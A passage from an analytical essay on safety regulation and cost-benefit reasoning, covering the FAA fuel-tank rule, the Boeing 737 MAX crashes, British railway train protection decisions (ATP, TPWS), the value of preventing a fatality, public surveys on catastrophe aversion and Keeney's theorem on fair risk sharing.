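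The FAA concluded that the benefits justified the costs, although its best estimate showed the opposite. It pointed out that preventing one explosion by 2012, on an aircraft with 190 people aboard, would repay the whole cost. It also calculated a 26% chance that the benefits would exceed the costs. (GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration* (2008) gives 23%.) Neither point makes the expected benefits exceed the costs, because the $657 million benefit estimate already includes the chance of very large benefits.

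Some of the benefit was also doubtful. Passengers who stay at home spend their money on something else, so part of the $292 million is a loss to airlines but not to society. Leaving out the full $292 million reduces the benefits to about $460 million.

Catastrophe weighting could have justified the rule. With the exponent of 1.2 that the American reactor committee proposed in 1980, 142 deaths count as 383, and the benefits rise to about $1.4 billion. The FAA instead appealed to a policy of dealing with threats whenever a practicable solution exists, which is closer to ALARP than to expected value.

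Cost still affected the fuel tank rule. Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008) reports that early cost estimates ran as high as $36 billion, and that the FAA exempted existing cargo aircraft because of the expense. But the rule covered new cargo aircraft, even though this would cost $37 million and bring less than $1 million in benefits.

The FAA thus approved a measure that cost 1.5 times its priced benefit. The NRC ordered vents that cost 2.6 times their priced benefit and rejected filters that would have cost 12 times theirs. These decisions don't show that either agency accepts higher costs for safety than the other. The accident record also can't show whether the fuel-tank rule was worth its cost, because the FAA expected fewer than two explosions in 35 years without it.

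### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

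The design passed the safety assessment because Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. The ban on single failures did not apply to major failures, which were also allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it.

If the sensor failed once in 100,000 hours, the highest rate allowed for a major failure, at least 9,999 crews in 10,000 would have to recover to keep crashes to no more than one in a billion hours. Three crews faced the failure in service, and two crashed. The third, which flew the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed, had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

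The pilots were supposed to be an independent safeguard, but the faulty sensor affected them as well. It caused a false stall warning and conflicting instrument readings, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. The MAX had made roughly 500,000 flights before it was grounded. If these averaged two hours, the two crashes amount to about one crash per 500,000 flight hours, or 2,000 times the limit.

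Regulators already knew that relying on pilots in this way was risky. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* warns, in guidance on a 2007 rule about crew errors, that manufacturers had sometimes kept features known to cause mistakes because training was supposed to compensate. The FAA's 2024 guidance lists sensors that feed several systems as a possible common cause of failure. At Congress's instruction, it also asks manufacturers to document how quickly pilots need to respond.

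But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, a manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Testing crews in simulators with all the alarms sounding can reveal that this assumption is wrong, but it can't show that only one crew in 10,000 would fail.

### How bounded is a fleet?

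At $10 million per life, the 346 deaths come to about $3.5 billion. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion in compensation, lost production and other expenses. Some of that was not a loss to society because, for example, airlines that flew other aircraft gained passengers and Airbus gained orders. But even if only half of the $20 billion was a loss to society, that loss was about three times the value of the lives.

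The full $23.5 billion is nearly $12 billion per crash, ten times what the FAA had assumed for a fuel-tank explosion. Including the risk of a grounding would have changed the fuel-tank decision. If one explosion in ten led to a grounding that cost $10 billion, the rule's benefits would have doubled to about $1.3 billion and exceeded its costs. One in ten may be too pessimistic, because the 747 fleet kept flying after TWA 800.

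Preventing the MAX crashes would have been cheap by comparison. Boeing's corrected software compares the two sensors the aircraft already carried and disables MCAS if their readings disagree. An expected-value test would have justified that change at almost any plausible price, so the failure was in the safety assessment, not the spending rule.

Together the crashes and the grounding cost about a seventh as much as Fukushima. The loss stayed that low because a broken sensor affects one aircraft at a time, which gives regulators a chance to ground the rest. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying until the second crash.

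A fault that hit many aircraft at once, perhaps through shared software or a corrupted satellite signal, would leave no time to ground them. If it brought down 100 airliners with 142 people on each, 14,200 people would die. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $142 billion, not far short of Fukushima's. The limit of one in a billion restricts only the average number of failures per flight hour, which is the same whether 100 aircraft crash on one day or over 50 years.

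## British railways: train protection and the price of a multiple-death accident

In 1995 the British government refused to fit the whole railway with a system that stops trains passing red signals, because it would have cost about £14 million for each death prevented. Four years later the government ordered a simpler system, which ended up costing about £11 million per death prevented. The railway also used to value preventing a death in a large accident at nearly three times the figure for a death on the roads. It dropped this premium in 2003, after several surveys found little public support for it.

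### A remedy for a different accident

On 12 December 1988 a crowded train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, and 35 people died. Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the public inquiry, wrote that the railway should treat "absolute safety" as a gospel. His 93 recommendations appear in *Clapham Rail Crash* (2022), published by JESIP, a programme that helps Britain's emergency services work together. He recommended that British Rail, the state-owned operator, install Automatic Train Protection (ATP) within five years of choosing a design, with priority for the busiest lines. British Rail had already promised to install ATP, but more slowly.

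ATP monitors a train's speed continuously and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast for the track or the signals ahead, which protects against a driver missing a red signal. *Signalling system evolution and historical context* points out that it would not have prevented the Clapham crash. Faulty wiring had made a signal show the wrong colour, and ATP can only enforce what the signals show.

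British Rail tested ATP on two lines, the Great Western and the Chiltern. The equipment worked, but by 1994 it was clearly poor value. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, put the present value of the cost at £482 million over 20 years. The casualties prevented were worth £25 million, at £784,000 per death, and the damage and disruption avoided were worth another £32 million. The casualty figure includes injuries, with a serious injury counting as a tenth of a death. The cost per death prevented, after subtracting the avoided damage, is therefore

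(482 − 32) / (25 / 0.784) = £14.1 million

This matches a 1994 figure from the magazine Branch Line News, which summed up automatic train protection as "Doubtful value, £14m per death", according to Railway Citation Index's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP)* (1994).

The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, turned down network-wide ATP in March 1995. He told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent caused only about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, had advised him that other safety measures would save more lives for the money. One was a device to remind drivers waiting at a red signal not to set off, which could provide up to a quarter of ATP's benefit.

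### The large crash that British Rail left out

British Rail knew that its calculation was incomplete. The worst accident until then that ATP could have prevented had killed seven people, at Paisley in 1979. British Rail said in its 1994 report that it was "all too easy" to imagine an accident ten times as deadly, but that there was no ready way to quantify this (quoted in Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004, *Evaluating train protection systems*).

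ATP's costs exceeded its benefits by £425 million. At the 8% discount rate used in the calculation, that is equivalent to £43 million a year for 20 years. At £784,000 per death, ATP would have had to prevent 55 more deaths a year to pay for itself, or a crash with 70 deaths every 15 months. If every death were valued at £2 million, the higher of two values British Rail was using by then, preventing one such crash every three and a half years would have been enough.

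Two crashes that ATP could have prevented, at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, killed 38 people in total. That is between four and five deaths a year over the nearly nine years from the refusal to the end of 2003, when a replacement system was in place. To justify its cost, even at the higher value, ATP would have needed to prevent about 20 deaths a year on top of those already in the calculation. Leaving out catastrophes was a mistake, but including them would not have changed the answer.

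Riddington and colleagues disagree, at least for the busy route from Paddington to Didcot, west of London, where both crashes happened. They simulated 25 years of accidents 1,000 times, including rare crashes with many deaths, and found that ATP's benefits exceeded its costs in more than half of the runs. They argued that simulation is more informative than a single expected value. It does show the spread of possible results, but the average over many runs is the expected value one would calculate directly from the same inputs. The more favourable answer must therefore come from the inputs, which included a value of £3.22 million per death in 2000 prices. The researchers also chose the route after the crashes, which makes it a poor guide to the rest of the network. Still, equipment can be worth its cost on a busy, fast line even if it isn't on a quiet branch line, and Mawhinney had left open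 using ATP on parts of the network.

### The cheaper system

The railway developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) as a quick and inexpensive substitute. Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems* describes two loops on the track before a signal. When the signal is red, the first loop starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the second loop before the time is up, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. Another pair of loops at the signal stops any train that passes it at red.

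TPWS can stop a train travelling at 74 mph within the usual 200 yards of clear track beyond the signal, if the brakes are good enough, but about a third of the network allowed higher speeds. The system can also fail without the driver knowing. A public inquiry later estimated that it would prevent about two thirds of the deaths from trains passing red signals.

The government made TPWS compulsory in the summer of 1999, a few weeks before Ladbroke Grove. It was then expected to cost close to the railway's basic value of £0.95 million per death prevented, according to Railway Gazette. The estimated total cost kept rising, from £130–155 million in the government's 1999 assessment to about £330 million in 2000 (Hansard 2000). The next table divides each estimate, less £40 million of avoided damage, by the 47 deaths that Evans's figures imply TPWS would prevent over 20 years. It ignores inflation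 between the estimates.

| Estimate | Cost of TPWS | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Government assessment, 1999 | £130–155 million | £1.9–2.4 million |
| Industry, 2000 | £330 million | £6.1 million |
| Public inquiry, 2001 | More than £450 million | More than £8.7 million |
| Evans, 2002 prices | £550 million | £10.8 million |

The 1999 decision is therefore weaker evidence of catastrophe weighting than it appears from the final cost. On the government's estimate, a disproportion factor of less than 3 would have justified TPWS without any premium for large accidents. The decision to continue as the cost rose needs a different explanation.

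### After Southall and Ladbroke Grove

At Southall, an express train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express's ATP equipment was not in use, and its older warning system, which sounds an alarm in the cab, was switched off because of a fault. At Ladbroke Grove, 31 people died when a train passed a red signal and hit another almost head-on. According to Dyer, TPWS would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall.

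John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, and Lord Cullen, who led the one on Ladbroke Grove, then held a joint inquiry into train protection. Some witnesses wanted to abandon TPWS and move straight to the new European Train Control System, a full form of ATP. Uff and Cullen decided that cancelling TPWS would not bring the European system any sooner. They accepted that any full system would cost many times what a cost-benefit analysis could support, but found a consensus in favour of one. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports that they wanted the European system by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h.

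The inquiry recommended legislation because the ordinary safety duty was too weak. Railtrack, which then owned the tracks, could impose new safety requirements on train operators only if those requirements were reasonably practicable. A specific regulation would make that test irrelevant, as one had for TPWS. The companies also had less reason to object because the state would provide most of the money through subsidies.

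The US Congress went further in 2008, requiring Positive Train Control, the American version of ATP, after a crash in California killed 25 people. The following table compares the three decisions, using Evans's figures.

| | ATP, Britain | TPWS, Britain | Positive Train Control, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
| Deaths prevented, counting injuries as fractions | 32 | 47 | 79 |
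| Cost per death prevented | £14 million | £11 million | $165 million |
| Official value of preventing a death | £0.784 million | £1.25 million | $6 million |
| Cost as a multiple of that value | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Decision | Refused | Installed | Required by law |

The two British columns differ less than they appear to, because Evans discounted ATP's costs and benefits at 8% a year but did not discount those of TPWS. Hansard (1996) gives British Rail's undiscounted net cost for ATP as £759 million over 20 years. If ATP's benefits were spread evenly over that period, it would prevent about 65 deaths without discounting, at a cost of roughly £12 million each. Inflation between 1994 and 2002 would raise that figure slightly. The government thus rejected ATP and accepted TPWS, which turned out to be only slightly better value.

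TPWS appears to have worked. Before it, drivers passing red signals caused at most one fatal accident every two years. Evans found no fatal accidents between the installation of TPWS and early 2012 that ATP could have prevented. If the old rate had been exactly one every two years, the chance of eight years without such an accident would be about 2%. The true rate was somewhat lower and was already falling, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

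The success of TPWS also made any better system much more expensive per life saved. In 2002 an industry report estimated that introducing the European system on an accelerated timetable would cost £75 million per life saved. The figure was so high partly because TPWS left fewer deaths to prevent. If TPWS has already prevented two thirds of the deaths, a full system that would have cost £14 million per death prevented on an unprotected railway costs £42 million for each remaining death.

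The same report argued that faster installation would increase deaths overall, because disruption to rail services would push passengers onto the roads, which are more dangerous. Evans and a colleague later studied a related effect and found that raising fares to pay for a system like ATP would change total deaths very little. The European system's poor value for money was a better reason for delay than the claim that installing it faster would increase deaths.

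The joint inquiry meant TPWS to last no more than ten years, but it is still in use. Railway Gazette describes a recent industry strategy for managing the risk until the European system is widespread. It also discusses collisions near Salisbury in 2021 and at Talerddig in Wales in 2024, to which slippery rails contributed. Poor grip weakens braking whether a driver or a computer applies the brakes, so it is a shared cause of failure.

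### Two prices for a death

When British Rail was deciding about ATP, it had two values for preventing a death. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) trace their history in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*. The lower value, £715,330 in 1992 prices, was the same as for roads. British Rail used it where passengers or staff had substantial control over the danger, such as falling from a platform. The higher value, £2 million (2.8 times as much), applied where many people were at risk and had little control, or where the risk was already high.

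The multiplier of 2.8 came from a panel of people with long experience of safety decisions, who judged the importance of six factors. These included catastrophic potential, dread, lack of control and the blame that the railway would receive, so only part of the 2.8 reflects the number of deaths. For comparison, the American reactor committee's exponent of 1.2 would multiply the weight of each death by 2.5 in an accident that killed 100 people and by 1.6 in one that killed ten.

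The premium was too small to make ATP compulsory under a moderate disproportion factor. With a factor of 3, the spending limit at the higher value would have been £6 million per death, less than ATP's cost of £14 million. A factor of 10 would have raised the limit to £20 million and made ATP compulsory, but only at the higher value.

The premium mattered more for TPWS. By 2002 the railway's higher value had reached £3.46 million, according to Hansard (2002). With a factor of 3, the limit was £10.4 million, just below the final cost of £10.8 million per death. With the same factor, the road value of £1.25 million would have given a limit of £3.75 million.

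In the same parliamentary answer, a minister said that HSE no longer encouraged the railway to use a higher figure than the road one. HSE had changed its position because of expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry and research into what people would pay to reduce risks. In 2003 the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a new industry body, adopted the road value for every railway death, however many people died in the accident.

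### The rule today

RSSB still uses a single value of preventing a fatality, which it updated in 2025–26, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. In its guidance, RSSB tells companies to multiply the expected reduction in risk by this value and to adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the result. RSSB calls this a requirement. A measure that prevents 30 deaths in one crash therefore has the same safety benefit as one that prevents 30 fatal falls from platforms, if both are equally likely to succeed.

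The industry agreed on this approach in 2008, in *Taking Safe Decisions*. Until then, companies had been too cautious because they were unsure how to weigh risk against cost, according to *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017). The agreement leaves public concern about large accidents to government. This fits the history of TPWS, where ministers, not train companies, decided to go beyond the ordinary test. Network Rail Consulting's *Taking Safe Decisions* adds that HSE's three regions of tolerability are a guide for regulators and not a legal requirement.

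The disproportion factor may nevertheless still include a premium for large accidents. Jones-Lee and Spackman describe an old rule of thumb from the railway inspectorate that its successor, the Office of Rail Regulation, did not appear to reject. Where individual risk was low, the factor was 1 to 2 if there was no societal risk and 3 if there was some. Where individual risk was high, it was 3 to 10. An analyst who used this rule could drop the separate value for large accidents and still justify spending up to three times as much to prevent them.

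Jones-Lee, Spackman and Evans think the word "gross" is no longer needed. When the courts introduced the gross disproportion test in 1949, there was no official value for preventing a death, and the dead miner's widow received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices, so it made sense to require much higher spending on safety. The official value in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as high, so multiplying it further is harder to justify. But the regulator has kept the test, arguing that Parliament would have used different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different one.

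ORR, now the Office of Rail and Road, reviewed the industry and found that companies still did not test reasonable practicability consistently. It recommended better training and, according to its announcement of the review, a new cost-benefit tool for Network Rail, which now runs the tracks. Neither recommendation would bring back a higher value for large accidents.

### What London Underground passengers said

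The research that ended the premium began after a fire at King's Cross Underground station killed 31 people in 1987. About half of all deaths on the Underground were likely to come from accidents with ten or more victims, so London Underground wanted to know whether to place a higher value on preventing those deaths. The economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes ran the main study in early 1994. About 220 people who used both the Underground and cars discussed the subject in 30 groups of six to eight, then answered the questions individually.

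The first question was whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, while 67% disagreed and 13% were neutral.

Participants then chose between two safety schemes that cost the same and would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. One would prevent deaths in large accidents and the other in small ones. Of the participants, 46% preferred the scheme for small accidents, 23% preferred the one for large accidents, and 31% thought them equally good.

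Anyone who preferred one scheme also said how many deaths the other would have to prevent to be just as good. On a simple average of the answers, a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times a death in a small one. The researchers later decided that this kind of average is misleading. Suppose one person values deaths in large accidents twice as highly as deaths in small ones, and another values them half as highly. The two ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, which looks like a premium for large accidents. If the value for small accidents is divided by the value for large ones instead, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and the same average of 1.25 looks like a premium for small accidents.

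Their better method scores each person's preferred option as 1 and the other as a fraction, then compares the average scores. In the example, both options average 0.75, so neither gets a premium. On this method, the participants valued preventing a death in a large Underground accident 0.79 times as much as preventing one in a small accident.

Some of them may have chosen the scheme that seemed more likely to work, even though the schemes were supposed to prevent the same number of deaths. In discussion, people doubted that spending could prevent large accidents, because each has its own unpredictable cause. The 0.79 may therefore understate how bad people think large accidents are. The first question avoids this problem because it does not mention safety schemes, and most people still rejected a premium.

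### Later surveys

Researchers repeated the exercise for the national railway in 1998, with 130 people. Only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. After Ladbroke Grove, when memories of a large accident were fresh, HSE commissioned another study of 150 people, and the share rose only to 23%. Overall, the second group valued preventing a rail death and a road death almost equally, although people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train valued preventing a rail death about 16% more.

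In 2006 RSSB paid for a much larger survey. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)*, asked people to compare other deaths with the death of one adult passenger who was behaving responsibly. They surveyed 1,033 people at home and 1,957 online, with very similar results. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, a death in a large collision caused by a signal failure counted 1.18 times as much as that passenger's death, and a death in a large tunnel fire 1.11 times as much.

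This is the best evidence for a premium in the British railway surveys, and the premium is small. Adding 18% to the value of the casualties that ATP would have prevented raises its total benefit from £57 million to £61.5 million, against a cost of £482 million. Respondents cared much more about who was to blame than about the number of victims. They gave a drunk passenger who fell from a platform a third of the weight they gave one who behaved responsibly. RSSB doubted that it could defend this discount in court, so it did not adopt it.

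Surveys of this kind can give very unreliable answers. In a 2007 online survey, more than a fifth of the people who compared two injuries said the one that healed faster and needed no hospital visit was worse. The studies are good evidence about train crashes but weaker evidence about reactors, because none of them covered thousands of deaths or a ruined region.

### Experiments on larger numbers

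In 2017 the economists Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies of attitudes to catastrophe from psychology, decision research and economics. They compared situations with the same expected deaths, as with activities A and B, and found more evidence against a special aversion to catastrophes than for it.

One reason for the mixed results is that answers depend on wording. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time, 78% took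 the gamble. Most of this group therefore accepted the risk of the larger disaster when the question was about deaths, which is also how regulators usually describe accidents.

Rheinberger had tested the idea directly in 2010 by asking people to choose between accidents that killed from one to 100 people. Neither members of the public nor specialists in natural hazards wanted to pay extra to avoid the larger ones. The French nuclear specialists who answered Momal's questionnaire did show an aversion to larger accidents, but they may have been allowing for doubt about the probabilities.

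If the public doesn't want a premium, it is harder to explain why governments keep acting as if it did. Evans suggests that when an industry controls its operations closely, as rail and aviation do, people tend to think it should prevent every preventable accident. Once ATP existed, a collision caused by a train passing a red signal was preventable. A minister who refuses ATP can expect blame for the next crash, while nobody will identify the people whom the same money could have saved elsewhere. This gives the minister a strong reason to overspend, but it does not make a death in a crash worse than other deaths.

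### Accidents as signals

In 1984 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued against formulas that weight an accident by its number of deaths, including those that raise the number to a power. In their view, people react to what an accident reveals about future danger. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident may cause enormous alarm if it suggests that experts don't understand the technology. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, but the reaction to it was extremely expensive.

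Rail accidents can produce such signals too. In October 2000 a train derailed at Hatfield, north of London, when a cracked rail broke. Four people died, compared with 31 at Ladbroke Grove a year earlier, so any formula based on deaths would have rated Hatfield as much the smaller accident. But the crack suggested that other rails might be about to break, and Railtrack imposed speed limits all over the country. Services were severely disrupted for months, and Railtrack was insolvent within a year.

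A regulator can include these effects without giving extra weight to deaths. Suppose a crash that kills four people has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to £500 million of disruption. The expected cost of disruption is £50 million, compared with £8 million for the deaths, valued at £2 million each.

But some of the alarm may be justified. If an accident reveals that other rails are cracked, slowing the trains prevents deaths, and part of the cost is due to cracks that existed before the accident. Inspection would have found the cracks more cheaply. A regulator who counts the cost of alarm should therefore spend more on inspection as well as on preventing crashes.

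### Keeney's theorem

There is also a theoretical argument against catastrophe weighting. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that it conflicts with a preference for sharing risk fairly, if people's risks are independent and an outcome's value depends only on how many people die.

Suppose two people face independent risks of death, p and q. The chance that both die is pq, the chance that neither dies is 1 − p − q + pq, and the chance that exactly one dies is p + q − 2pq. Making the risks more equal, without changing their sum, increases pq. Two deaths and no deaths both become more likely, and exactly one death becomes less likely, but the expected number of deaths stays the same. Someone who prefers the more equal risks must therefore think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one.

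In the most extreme case, one person is certain to die and the other is safe. The fairer alternative gives each an independent 50% chance of death. The table below compares these with a third option, a single coin toss that decides which of the two dies. The table's last line uses the exponent of 1.2, so two deaths count as 2.3.

| | One person dies for certain | Separate 50% risks | One coin toss |
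|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody dies | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Chance that one person dies | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that both die | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted deaths | 1 | 1.07 | 1 |

A regulator using the exponent would rather condemn one of two people to death than expose both to equal, independent risks. Keeney extended the result to larger groups. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and prefers equal risks must also prefer activity B, with its rare large accident, to activity A.

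The coin toss shows what is wrong with the assumptions. It is as fair as the separate risks, and it can never kill both people. Most people who care about fairness would prefer it to condemning one person, although exactly one person dies either way. A formula that counts only deaths rates the two options equally, so it can't represent a concern for fairness. A regulator that considers fairness separately can prefer equal risks and still dislike large accidents.

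Keeney's analysis also assumes that risks are independent, but passengers on the same train, or neighbours of the same reactor, can be killed by the same event. In 2018 Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extended the analysis to risks linked in this way, and found that making risks more equal makes the situation more catastrophic only under certain conditions. With activities A and B, individual risks are already equal, so fairness gives no reason to choose either.

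Even where Keeney's assumptions hold, the conflict is usually tiny. Suppose a job on the track carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death. If two workers share it equally and their risks are independent, each has a 1 in 2,000 risk, and the chance that both die in the same year is 1 in 4 million. With an exponent of 1.2, sharing the job raises the weighted harm by less than a hundredth of 1%.
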